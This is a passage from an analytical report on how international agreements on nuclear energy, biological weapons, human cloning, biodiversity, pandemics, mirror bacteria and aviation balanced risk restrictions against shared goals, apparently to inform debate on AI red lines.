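| Declarations on the spread of weapons only | Irish resolution, 1961 | Restriction |
| Treaties on the spread of weapons only | Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | Restriction; the global treaty of 1968 is a tie |
| Conventions on reactor accidents only | Assistance convention, 1986 | Affirmative goal |

Dating the treaties by their entry into force would not change these results. A restriction comes first only under the rules that leave out the IAEA Statute, either because it mixes restrictions with shared goals or because it is mainly about something other than weapons. Leaving it out is hard to justify, since the agency it created in 1956 later became the inspector for both Tlatelolco and the NPT. Neither treaty could have relied on the agency's safeguards if governments had not first agreed to promote nuclear energy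 together.

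## Biotechnology: bans and promises of cooperation

Biological weapons are the best historical example of restrictions coming before shared goals. In 1925, governments agreed not to use them, almost fifty years before anyone spliced genes from one organism into another and long before any treaty dealt with sharing the benefits of biology. Later agreements on biology, from cloning to pandemics, fit this pattern much less well.

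### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Geneva Protocol came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, where delegates wanted to outlaw the poison gas of the First World War. Poland proposed adding "bacteriological methods of warfare", which no army had yet used on a large scale. Governments had little to lose by giving up an undeveloped weapon, so loss aversion would predict easy agreement. The protocol sets no affirmative goal, so it counts purely as a restriction against a grave risk.

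It was also shallow. States promised not to use the weapons but remained free to develop and stockpile them. Many, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined on the condition that the promise would lapse if an enemy broke it, so in practice they promised only not to be the first to use the weapons. Japan signed but did not ratify until 1970, and its army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The United States ratified in 1975.

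The restriction comes first only if a history of the field leaves out disease control. European governments began meeting to coordinate quarantine in 1851 and in 1892 adopted a sanitary convention for ships passing through the Suez Canal. The convention was meant to keep cholera out of Europe without needlessly delaying trade, so under the rule for technical standards it counts as both a restriction and a goal. In 1959 the World Health Assembly adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox. The Cold War rivals therefore shared an affirmative goal in biology thirteen years before they agreed to give up biological weapons altogether.

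### A ban without inspectors

For most of the 1960s, disarmament negotiators dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Progress was slow, partly because armies still valued gas and a ban on it would need inspections. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately.

The United States then removed most of its reasons to object. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. A six-month government review had concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the wind can carry them back to the attacker. The country's nuclear weapons could already deter an attack.

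The United States may have had reasons beyond low military value for giving up biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill large numbers of people. On this account, Nixon's announcement was partly a misleading message to poorer countries, which might otherwise have built biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam was another likely motive. These explanations are compatible, because a weapon can be very deadly and still add little to a nuclear arsenal. If so, the United States had more to gain from keeping the weapon from others than from having it.

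The Soviet government dropped its objection to a separate treaty in March 1971, and the superpowers submitted identical drafts that August. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It has no inspectorate. Under Article V, members consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

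The United States could accept such weak provisions because it had already decided to disarm and thought the Soviet Union would gain little from a violation. Verification matters most when a hidden breach could do serious damage.

The Soviet government evidently valued biological weapons more than the United States did. After signing the convention, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though it was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that hold the official text and receive ratifications. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The ban required little of the United States beyond what Nixon had already promised, but it required a great deal of the Soviet Union, which did not comply.

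The narrow ban in the Biological Weapons Convention helped to produce a broader and deeper agreement. The convention's preamble describes the ban as "a first possible step" towards one on chemical weapons, and Article IX commits members to keep negotiating. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed 21 years later, but only after negotiators had solved the verification problem they set aside in 1972. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign.

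### The ban and the promise

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden germs. This wording covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, but it makes compliance depend on purpose. An inspector who finds a banned missile has found a violation, but one who finds anthrax may not have, because laboratories are allowed to grow it to test vaccines. A laboratory can also destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive.

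Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, a phrase that also appears in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the convention contains both a ban and a promise of cooperation, it counts as a tie between risk restrictions and shared goals.

That classification understates how much the restriction took priority over the promise of cooperation. Unlike the states that bargained for nuclear technology in 1968, the United States renounced biological weapons before anyone had promised it anything, and most other governments had no such weapons to give up. The superpowers would probably have agreed to the ban without Article X. The ban was also more precise than the promise. Article II gives states nine months from the convention's entry into force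 to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, whereas Article X specifies no amount, deadline or responsible body.

The two commitments also conflict in practice. A fermenter can produce vaccines or weapons. A government that refuses to export one can cite Article III, which prohibits helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, while the buyer can cite Article X. The Australia Group, made up mostly of Western countries, has coordinated export controls on materials for chemical weapons since 1985 and later added materials for biological weapons. Iran and several other developing countries have long argued that these controls deny them what Article X promised.

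### Verification talks from 1995 to 2026

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen the convention. Their mandate covered compliance and the implementation of Article X. By the spring of 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits to check the declarations, and accept investigations if another member suspected a breach. It also provided for technical cooperation.

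The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. Its delegation argued that inspections would not catch a determined violator and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's members suspended their review conference for a year.

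The immediate cause of the protocol's failure was a disagreement over how to verify compliance with the ban, but a dispute over Article X added to the difficulty. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to limit the Australia Group's export controls, and Western governments refused. The United States rejected the protocol before negotiators had settled this dispute, so nobody knows whether the dispute would have made the protocol fail anyway.

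Both disputes continue in a working group that members set up in 2022. It covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, cooperation under Article X, and scientific developments. In August 2026 delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained deeply divided over export controls, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article by NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The delegates had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

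As the last session opened on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still lacks a way to verify compliance, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and a permanent scientific body (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Fifty-four years after the signing, neither the ban nor the promise of benefits has an institution to carry it out. Agreeing on the ban early did not make it easier for states to enforce it.

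### Asilomar and restraint by scientists

Writers often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference alongside these treaties as an example of early restraint. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how the work could resume. They matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each type of experiment and agreed to postpone the most dangerous.

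Asilomar is not evidence about what states agree on first, because the participants did not represent governments. They also already shared the affirmative goal of continuing the research. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so participants did not have to settle the most political questions.

National governments handled enforcement. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its research grants, then relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared. Scientists who depended on a common funder had a strong reason to comply, but rival states have no equivalent funder.

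### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning, which means creating a child with the same genes as an existing person, seemed an ideal subject for a global ban. Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell, and within a year UNESCO's member states declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened a binding protocol against human cloning for signature, but only some of its member states joined.

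In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, which almost every government opposed. They deliberately left research cloning for later. In research cloning, scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and do not implant it in a womb. Britain and several other countries allowed this work or wanted to keep the option open. Proponents of AI red lines now recommend the same approach of starting with what everyone already opposes.

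The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries refused to treat reproductive cloning and research cloning separately. Many of them believed that creating and destroying any cloned human embryo was wrong, and feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would look like approval of research cloning. The American delegation also argued that such a treaty would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories had cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop someone from implanting one.

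A simplified ranking shows why agreement on the central prohibition was not enough.

| Outcome | States seeking a total ban | States protecting research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all cloning | 1st | 3rd |
| Ban on reproductive cloning only | 3rd | 1st |
| No treaty | 2nd | 2nd |

Both groups of states wanted to stop reproductive cloning, but each preferred no treaty to the other's version. If the states seeking a total ban had ranked the limited ban second, ahead of no treaty, it would have passed. They ranked it last because they expected it to legitimise research cloning, and perhaps because it would remove the pressure for a wider ban. Adding research cloning to the negotiations therefore prevented a possible agreement on reproductive cloning, which illustrates a drawback of issue linkage.

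In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone discussion of a cloning treaty for two years. The full Assembly shortened the delay to one year. In 2004 Costa Rica led about sixty countries in supporting a total ban, while Belgium led about twenty in supporting a treaty that would let each country decide on research cloning. Neither side could win broad enough support, and in November they gave up on a treaty and turned to an Italian proposal for a non-binding declaration.

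The declaration did not end the disagreement. UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports that the committee approved it in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The text asked governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. A government could read this as a ban on all cloning, or only on the kinds it already considered incompatible with human dignity.

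On 8 March the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, The Washington Times (2005) reported. Only 44 per cent of the 191 members voted for it. Opponents included Britain, China, France, India and Japan. Britain and others objected that the text did not explicitly allow embryo cloning for research, and said it would not affect work already under way, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), still lists the vote under the agenda item "International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings".

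The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning as evidence that humanity has come together "to establish binding rules", and credits it with creating a crucial norm against reproductive cloning. It is wrong about the rules, because the declaration is not binding. The claim about the norm has some basis, since many countries have outlawed reproductive cloning and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But UNESCO's members had already endorsed that norm without a vote in 1997, and medical risk and national laws would discourage the practice even without the declaration. The 2005 vote added a public record of countries' disagreement about research cloning.

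A clone would not threaten large-scale loss of life, so the episode is weak evidence of how governments respond to grave risks. It is better evidence about tactics, because diplomats failed to get a treaty even though they chose the narrowest prohibition available and nearly every government supported its content.

### From biodiversity to biosafety and benefit-sharing

Governments approached genetic resources in the opposite order. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature in June 1992, aimed to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It recognised each country's authority over the genetic material in its territory. A drug company looking for useful compounds in a rainforest would need the government's consent and an agreement on what the country would receive in return.

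The convention also required states to control the risks of releasing modified organisms, but only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and to consider a protocol on the subject. Strictly speaking, then, the restrictions and the shared goals came at the same time, but the convention was a framework that left most of the detailed controls for later.

Those controls came in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000. An exporter must notify the importing country before first shipping it a living modified organism, such as a seed, that will enter the environment. The importing country then has up to 270 days to assess the risks and decide. It may refuse the shipment even if scientists are uncertain about the harm. Grain for food, animal feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure, in which governments mainly publish their decisions on a shared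 website.

This exception reflected what the exporters were willing to accept. Talks had collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 after six exporting countries, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, resisted tighter controls on commodity crops. At the time, those three grew nearly all the world's genetically modified crops, and none of them has joined the protocol. It binds most of the countries that wanted controls but few of the countries whose exports the controls would restrict.

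The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in October 2010, set specific duties to carry out the third aim of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources. Each member must check that researchers and companies in its territory obtained genetic resources with the consent of the country that supplied them and agreed with that country on terms for sharing any benefits. For example, a company developing a drug from a foreign plant may have to show officials a permit from the plant's country of origin.

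In this field, states agreed first on a general goal, then on a specific restriction, and then on a specific version of the goal. This supports a narrower form of the ordering claim, that states work out how to limit a danger before how to divide a benefit. The ten-year gap between the protocols fits the theory that bargaining over gains is slow. But developing countries had accepted the 1992 convention partly because it promised those gains, so the early goal may have helped keep them in the regime until its controls were ready.

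### The Pandemic Agreement

Benefit-sharing became an issue in public health when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) at the end of 2006. It had learned that companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia might be unable to afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a compromise for influenza. Manufacturers that receive samples through WHO's network sign contracts with WHO, and can meet their obligations partly by reserving at least a tenth of their pandemic vaccine for it, either free or at an affordable price.

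The Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding instrument, according to WHO. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it donated. Governments would also have to improve prevention and surveillance. Although the agreement grew out of a disaster that killed millions, it bans no activity, so it counts mainly as an affirmative goal.

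Negotiators left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts this annex, so it is not yet binding. The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and binding contracts with manufacturers. They differ over who holds the samples and genetic sequences, and over when a company that uses them must give something in return.

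Under the African plan, countries or regions would keep control of samples and data. Manufacturers would have to accept their terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. At the November 2026 talks, Algeria, speaking for the African group and three other countries, called access and benefits "two inseparable pillars" and warned that countries would not trust "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

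*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing note for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that this exchange gives poorer countries little leverage, because manufacturers can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. A company that could sell a billion doses at $10 each would give up $1.8 billion by donating a tenth of them and selling another tenth at $2. It would sign such a contract only if getting the pathogen another way would cost it more than that, for example by delaying its vaccine. Once a laboratory has published the sequence, the delay may be short.

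Pakistan rejected this reasoning at the November talks. In Cullinan's account, its delegate said that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. This is a fair point about companies that need physical samples or want legal certainty, but those concerns would not deter a company that needs only the sequence. Love proposes imposing the obligation when a company seeks approval to sell its product. Governments already control that step and would not have to prove which sample the company had used.

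*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September members were still discussing even how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether the term includes influenza. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reports that after the November session they repeated their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027. Members agreed on the general aim in 2025 by postponing the question of who would provide what, and that question has now held up the whole agreement.

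### Mirror life

The newest proposed restriction in biology concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria from spreading through people, animals and plants.

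In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, published a warning in *Science*. They judged that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support research aimed at creating them. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Like those made at Asilomar, these recommendations come from experts and do not bind governments.

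The Biological Weapons Convention would already prohibit a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, because Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". It would not prohibit one made for peaceful research, even though an accidental release could be just as dangerous. A new ban would therefore have to cover mirror bacteria made for any purpose.

Many of the conditions that made the 1972 ban possible also hold for mirror bacteria. They have little obvious military value, since they could also infect the attacker's population, and no company depends on them. Chemists do not need living mirror cells to make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs that the body breaks down slowly. "No self-replicating mirror organisms" is also the kind of clear line Schelling thought rivals could recognise.

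The harder decision is how close research should be allowed to get to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, could help chemists produce drugs, but building one would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism would let this work continue and require governments to give up almost nothing today. A ban on the ribosome would offer a wider margin of safety, but governments would give up some medical benefits before anyone knew how large they were.

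## Aviation: common standards and security restrictions

Governments started with a restriction in military aviation but with common standards in civil aviation. In 1899 they banned bombing from the air, four years before the first powered aeroplane flight, and the ban expired in 1905. In 1919 they agreed on common rules for civil flights across borders, and about fifty years later they added restrictions against attacks on airliners.

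### The ban on bombing from balloons

At the First Hague Peace Conference in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar means. Other governments accepted it for five years, and only for wars between states that had joined. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, but bombing from them was mostly speculative. *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, lists the undeveloped state of aviation among the stated reasons for the agreement. The American delegate William Crozier argued for the time limit because aircraft might one day be accurate enough to shorten wars.

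This easy start fits loss aversion, but the time limit meant that governments had to decide again just as the weapon was becoming useful. By the time they met at The Hague in 1907, France and Germany had working airships. The conference renewed the ban until the close of a third peace conference, which never met, so the declaration is formally still in force. According to the historical note to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. An attempt at a permanent ban only added the words "by whatever means" to the rule against bombarding undefended towns.

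An Italian airman dropped bombs near Tripoli in 1911. Wilke and Doutaghi recount in *Legal technologies* that the French and British militaries later bombed people in Morocco, Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. In the First World War, German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians.

The ban failed because governments came to have more to lose by keeping it. A government that broke it in 1899 would have gained almost nothing, because a drifting balloon was hard to aim. By the end of the war, Britain alone had about 22,000 military aircraft, and a government that gave up bombing while its enemy continued would have lost a real advantage. Armies also wanted aircraft for scouting and for fighting other aircraft, so they would have built large air fleets even under a ban and could then have started bombing at short notice.

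### The air warfare rules of 1923

After the war, governments tried to limit what could be bombed instead of banning bombing. A commission of jurists from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923. Its draft, the *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy* (1923), also covered air warfare. Article 22 prohibited bombing intended to terrorise civilians, and Article 24 allowed attacks only on military objectives such as troops, arms factories and military transport routes.

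This line was much harder to observe than "no bombing". Near a land battle, an air force could bomb a town if it judged there was a "reasonable presumption" that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Wilke and Doutaghi conclude that lawyers at the time understood the rules as deliberately permissive, and that the drafters had European civilians in mind and left room for bombing in the colonies.

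Some governments would not accept even these rules. In April 1930 a British minister told Parliament that Britain had taken no steps to ratify the draft because the powers had not all agreed to it (Hansard, 1930). States did not adopt a detailed binding treaty on the subject until 1977, when Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibited indiscriminate attacks. This was 78 years after the balloon declaration. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

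### Disarmament and the plan for a world airline

The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932 also had to deal with the risk that airliners could be turned into bombers. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), France pointed out that arming a civil aircraft was enough to convert it. A country that gave up its bombers would therefore still fear a neighbour with a large airline. The conference's Air Commission had already agreed that any limit on air forces depended on preventing the military use of civil aircraft.

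France proposed that international bodies, called Air Transport Unions, should own every transport aircraft above a certain size. Companies under their control would run the routes with crews from all the member countries, and the unions would divide orders for new aircraft fairly among national manufacturers. The League could requisition the fleet at any time. France also promised lower subsidies and less wasteful competition. The plan combined disarmament with a shared airline intended to make disarmament safe. France maintained in its memorandum that the plan's difficulties could "easily be surmounted", but left the size limits blank.

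Similar ideas had wide support among British and American internationalists. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, describes proposals to give bombers and large airliners to the League, whose air force would enforce international law and disarmament. Countries would keep only light aircraft. Zaidi's book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, argues that the British plans reflected national enthusiasm for flying and pride in British air power, as well as fear of bombing and of German aviation. If so, some supporters were pursuing an affirmative goal and a restriction together.

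Fear of bombing was strong. In November 1932 the British minister Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster. Yet he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and placing civil aviation under international control, according to *World police for world peace* (2009).

The British government's proposal to abolish bombing passed a first reading in Geneva in May 1933, but the government still wanted an exception for itself that would allow bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions. The newspaper report *To Abolish Bombing* describes strong protests over this reservation. Time reported that a later draft kept the exception for places such as north-west India and Morocco and added another for attacks on submarines. France, which had a large submarine fleet, was unimpressed.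 Germany had by then left the conference, on 14 October 1933, and the talks continued into 1934 without result.

As in the atomic energy talks of 1946, governments shared a fear but did not agree on a common rule. Britain wanted to keep bombing in its empire, France wanted security against Germany, and Hitler wanted to rearm. Germany's departure might have ended the talks whatever the other governments had offered.

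Plans for an international air force survived the Second World War. Zaidi traces them into Article 45 of the UN Charter, which requires members to keep air force units ready for joint action, but the UN has never had an air force. After August 1945, many of the same campaigners turned from aviation to atomic energy and the proposals that led to the Baruch Plan.

### Rules for flying across borders

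Civil air law began with a dispute about security. In 1908 at least ten German balloons landed in France, carrying more than 25 people, most of them German officers. France invited other European governments to a conference in Paris in 1910. Delegates from 19 states drafted 55 articles on topics such as registration, rules of the road and radio equipment, according to *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War* by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt.

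The obstacle was disagreement about whether a state that restricted foreign aircraft had to restrict its own in the same way, not the technical rules. The delegates adjourned and never met again. The Spectator's *The Laws of the Air* (1910) reported that two or three governments "took fright at the immensity of the problems", which included national defence, customs and immigration. Sand and colleagues think a compromise was close.

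The Paris Convention of October 1919 settled the security question by giving each state complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. A state could close areas for military or public safety reasons. In return, members let each other's aircraft fly through their airspace in peacetime and use their public aerodromes, and they adopted common rules for certificates, licences and navigation. A permanent commission kept the technical rules up to date.

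The convention also barred aircraft from non-member countries unless they had special permission, a rule meant to reward membership. Many governments refused to ratify because the rule limited their freedom to bargain with non-members, whereas in Carraro and Marchiori's theory exclusive benefits attract members. The members softened the rule in October 1922, three months after the convention entered into force.

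### What governments agreed on at Chicago

In November 1944, delegates from 54 states met at a conference in Chicago to plan postwar civil aviation. The Soviet Union declined to attend. *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, by Sand, Lyon and Pratt, describes four rival plans. The United States wanted an organisation with executive powers over technical matters but only an advisory role in economic ones. Britain wanted the organisation to fix routes, fares and the number of flights, and Canada wanted it to license international airlines. Australia and New Zealand proposed that the world's governments jointly own and operate all international air services, but the conference rejected this early on.

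The rivalry was mainly commercial. The United States had a large stock of transport aircraft left from the war and expected to win in an open market, while Britain wanted time to catch up. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* shows that British plans for strong international management were also a way to protect British aviation from American competition.

The conference opened three main agreements for signature on 7 December 1944. By the end of 1960 they had very different numbers of members:

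| Agreement | What members accepted | Members at the end of 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on International Civil Aviation | Sovereignty, common technical standards and a permanent organisation | 83 |
| Transit Agreement | The right of scheduled airlines to fly over a country, or to land there to refuel | 55 |
| Transport Agreement | These rights, plus the right to carry passengers and cargo between members | 11 |

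Fewer states joined the agreements that involved more valuable commercial rights. This fits Krasner's argument that states struggle to divide gains even when they all want a common system. The United States, which had championed the Transport Agreement, withdrew from it in 1946, and governments have mostly negotiated commercial routes in pairs or small groups ever since.

The technical rules benefited all members at once. Under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, a foreign aircraft can use public airports, radio services and weather reports on the same terms as local aircraft. Its operator pays no customs duty on fuel that stays on board. Members must also recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if these meet the international minimum. Negotiating recognition pair by pair would have required 1,431 separate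 agreements among the 54 states at Chicago.

The negotiators also avoided the problem that had defeated the disarmament conference. In 1932 governments had concluded that they could not limit bombers without controlling airliners. The 1944 convention regulates airliners but does not apply to military aircraft, and Article 89 leaves members free to act as they choose in wartime.

### How ICAO adopts a standard

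The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the convention. A new standard or practice usually takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption.

Technical experts prepare a draft, and ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews it and makes a recommendation to the Council, which consists of 36 states elected by ICAO's members. Adopting an annex requires two-thirds of the Council, or 24 votes. The annex then takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of all members, or at least 97 governments, object.

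Article 38 still allows a government to depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary, as long as it notifies ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a government that does not change its own rules has sixty days to give notice. The Council then informs the other members. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* notes that the duty to notify does not extend to departures from recommended practices.

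If a country certifies an airliner that falls short of an international airworthiness standard, the certificate must list the shortcomings. The airliner can fly at home, but it needs permission from every foreign country it enters. Countries can legally file differences from the standards, but doing so can shut an airline out of other markets, so they largely follow the standards without outside enforcement. Over the high seas, where no government has sovereignty, Article 12 makes the international rules of the air binding without exceptions.

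Governments can let a standard pass more easily because they have the right to file a difference instead of adopting it. This right makes the standards less demanding legally, but the need for market access can make them more demanding in practice.

### Whether safety standards are restrictions

The GCSP article lists civil aviation among the fields that began with narrow risk reduction. That is true only if the early safety standards count as restrictions against grave risks, and there is a reasonable case that they do. An airworthiness standard prohibits aircraft that don't meet it from flying internationally, partly to prevent deaths. Article 44 of the Chicago Convention includes safety among ICAO's aims, and the preamble warns that the abuse of aviation could threaten general security.

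But governments needed a treaty to make other governments accept their certificates. Without one, they could still ground unsafe aircraft at home and, once they had sovereignty over their airspace, keep unsafe foreign ones out. Article 37 lists eleven subjects for standards. Most of these standards, including those for maps, log books, weather information and customs procedures, mainly help aircraft cross borders. Only a few, such as those for airworthiness, pilot licensing and the rules of the air, mainly help prevent crashes. A crash is also a smaller disaster than the wars and epidemics that the ordering claim usually concerns.

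| How safety standards count | Paris 1919 and Chicago 1944 | Effect on the ordering claim |
|---|---|---|
| As part of a system for crossing borders | Affirmative goal | Contradicts it |
| As restrictions, but not against a grave risk | Affirmative goal | Contradicts it |
| As restrictions against a grave risk | Tie | Does not support it |

None of these classifications puts restrictions first in civil aviation. Restrictions would come first only if a historian ignored the rights of passage and shared services in both conventions, or counted the balloon declaration of 1899 as the start of aviation law. That declaration expired fourteen years before the Paris Convention and contributed little to it.

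The failure in 1910 does support a weaker version of the ordering claim. Governments would not admit foreign aircraft until they had secured the right to exclude them. Sovereignty over airspace does not count as a restriction in this test, because it protects a state's freedom of action, but it addressed the fear that had stopped the earlier talks. Governments may therefore need some protection against the main danger before they cooperate, even if they do not need a ban.

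### Crises and the agreements that followed

Most major restrictions in civil aviation came after 1944, and several followed a particular disaster. The table shows the delay, to the nearest month, from the event to the adoption of the text, and then to its entry into force.

| Event | Agreement | Months to adoption | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking of an El Al airliner, July 1968 | Hague Convention on hijacking, December 1970 | 29 | 39 |
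| Bombing of a Swissair airliner, February 1970 | Montreal Convention on sabotage, September 1971 | 19 | 35 |
| Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, September 1983 | Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, May 1984 | 8 | 181 |
| Lockerbie bombing, December 1988 | Convention on marking plastic explosives, March 1991 | 26 | 114 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Beijing Convention on attacks using aircraft, September 2010 | 108 | 202 |

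The median delay was 26 months to adoption and nine and a half years to entry into force. A crisis seems to speed up the writing of a text much more than its ratification.

The length of the delay also depends on which event it is counted from. Hijacking attempts rose to more than eighty in 1969, so the El Al hijacking is only one plausible starting point for the 1970 convention. The delay would be nearly forty years from the first recorded hijacking, in Peru in 1931, and just over three months from September 1970, when Palestinian militants took several airliners and blew up three at a desert airstrip in Jordan. ICAO's lawyers had already drafted a convention by then, so those hijackings may have hastened its adoption but did not start the work. The convention requires a state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory to either extradite the suspect or submit the case for prosecution.

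Article 3 *bis* was the quickest to be adopted because it added little that was new. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, a rule that most governments already said they accepted. The ICAO Assembly adopted the amendment unanimously eight months after the Soviet fighter killed 269 people, but it then took more than fourteen years to get the 102 ratifications it needed to take effect.

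The plastic explosives convention required more, but only of a few manufacturers. Investigators believed that the Lockerbie bomb, which killed 270 people, contained Semtex, a Czechoslovak explosive that airport equipment had trouble detecting. The convention, which Czechoslovakia's government supported, bans the production of plastic explosives unless manufacturers add a chemical that detectors can find.

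A list of events that led to treaties cannot show how often disasters produce them. A bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 people in 1985, more than died at Lockerbie, but no new convention followed specifically from it. Governments did not amend the Chicago Convention after Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan airliner in 1973, killing 108. They also did not write a new treaty after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290, or after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298.

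Counting treaties will understate the effect of a crisis where governments already have an organisation that can change standards. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Aviation authorities responded without a treaty, by changing the phrases that pilots and controllers use and the way crews train. By 1988, Article 3 *bis* already covered attacks on airliners, although it was not yet in force.

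A crisis can also end an agreement. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations, agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. In October 1976 a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner, killing 73 people. Fidel Castro blamed the CIA, and Cuba cancelled the agreement.

Hijackers and most bombers belonged to private groups that few governments wanted to defend in public, so the treaties against them barely restricted national armed forces. The bombing of cities in the First World War was a far larger disaster than any of these attacks, but governments could not agree on a binding ban afterwards because many of them intended to use bomber aircraft themselves.

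## Environment: framework agreements and binding limits

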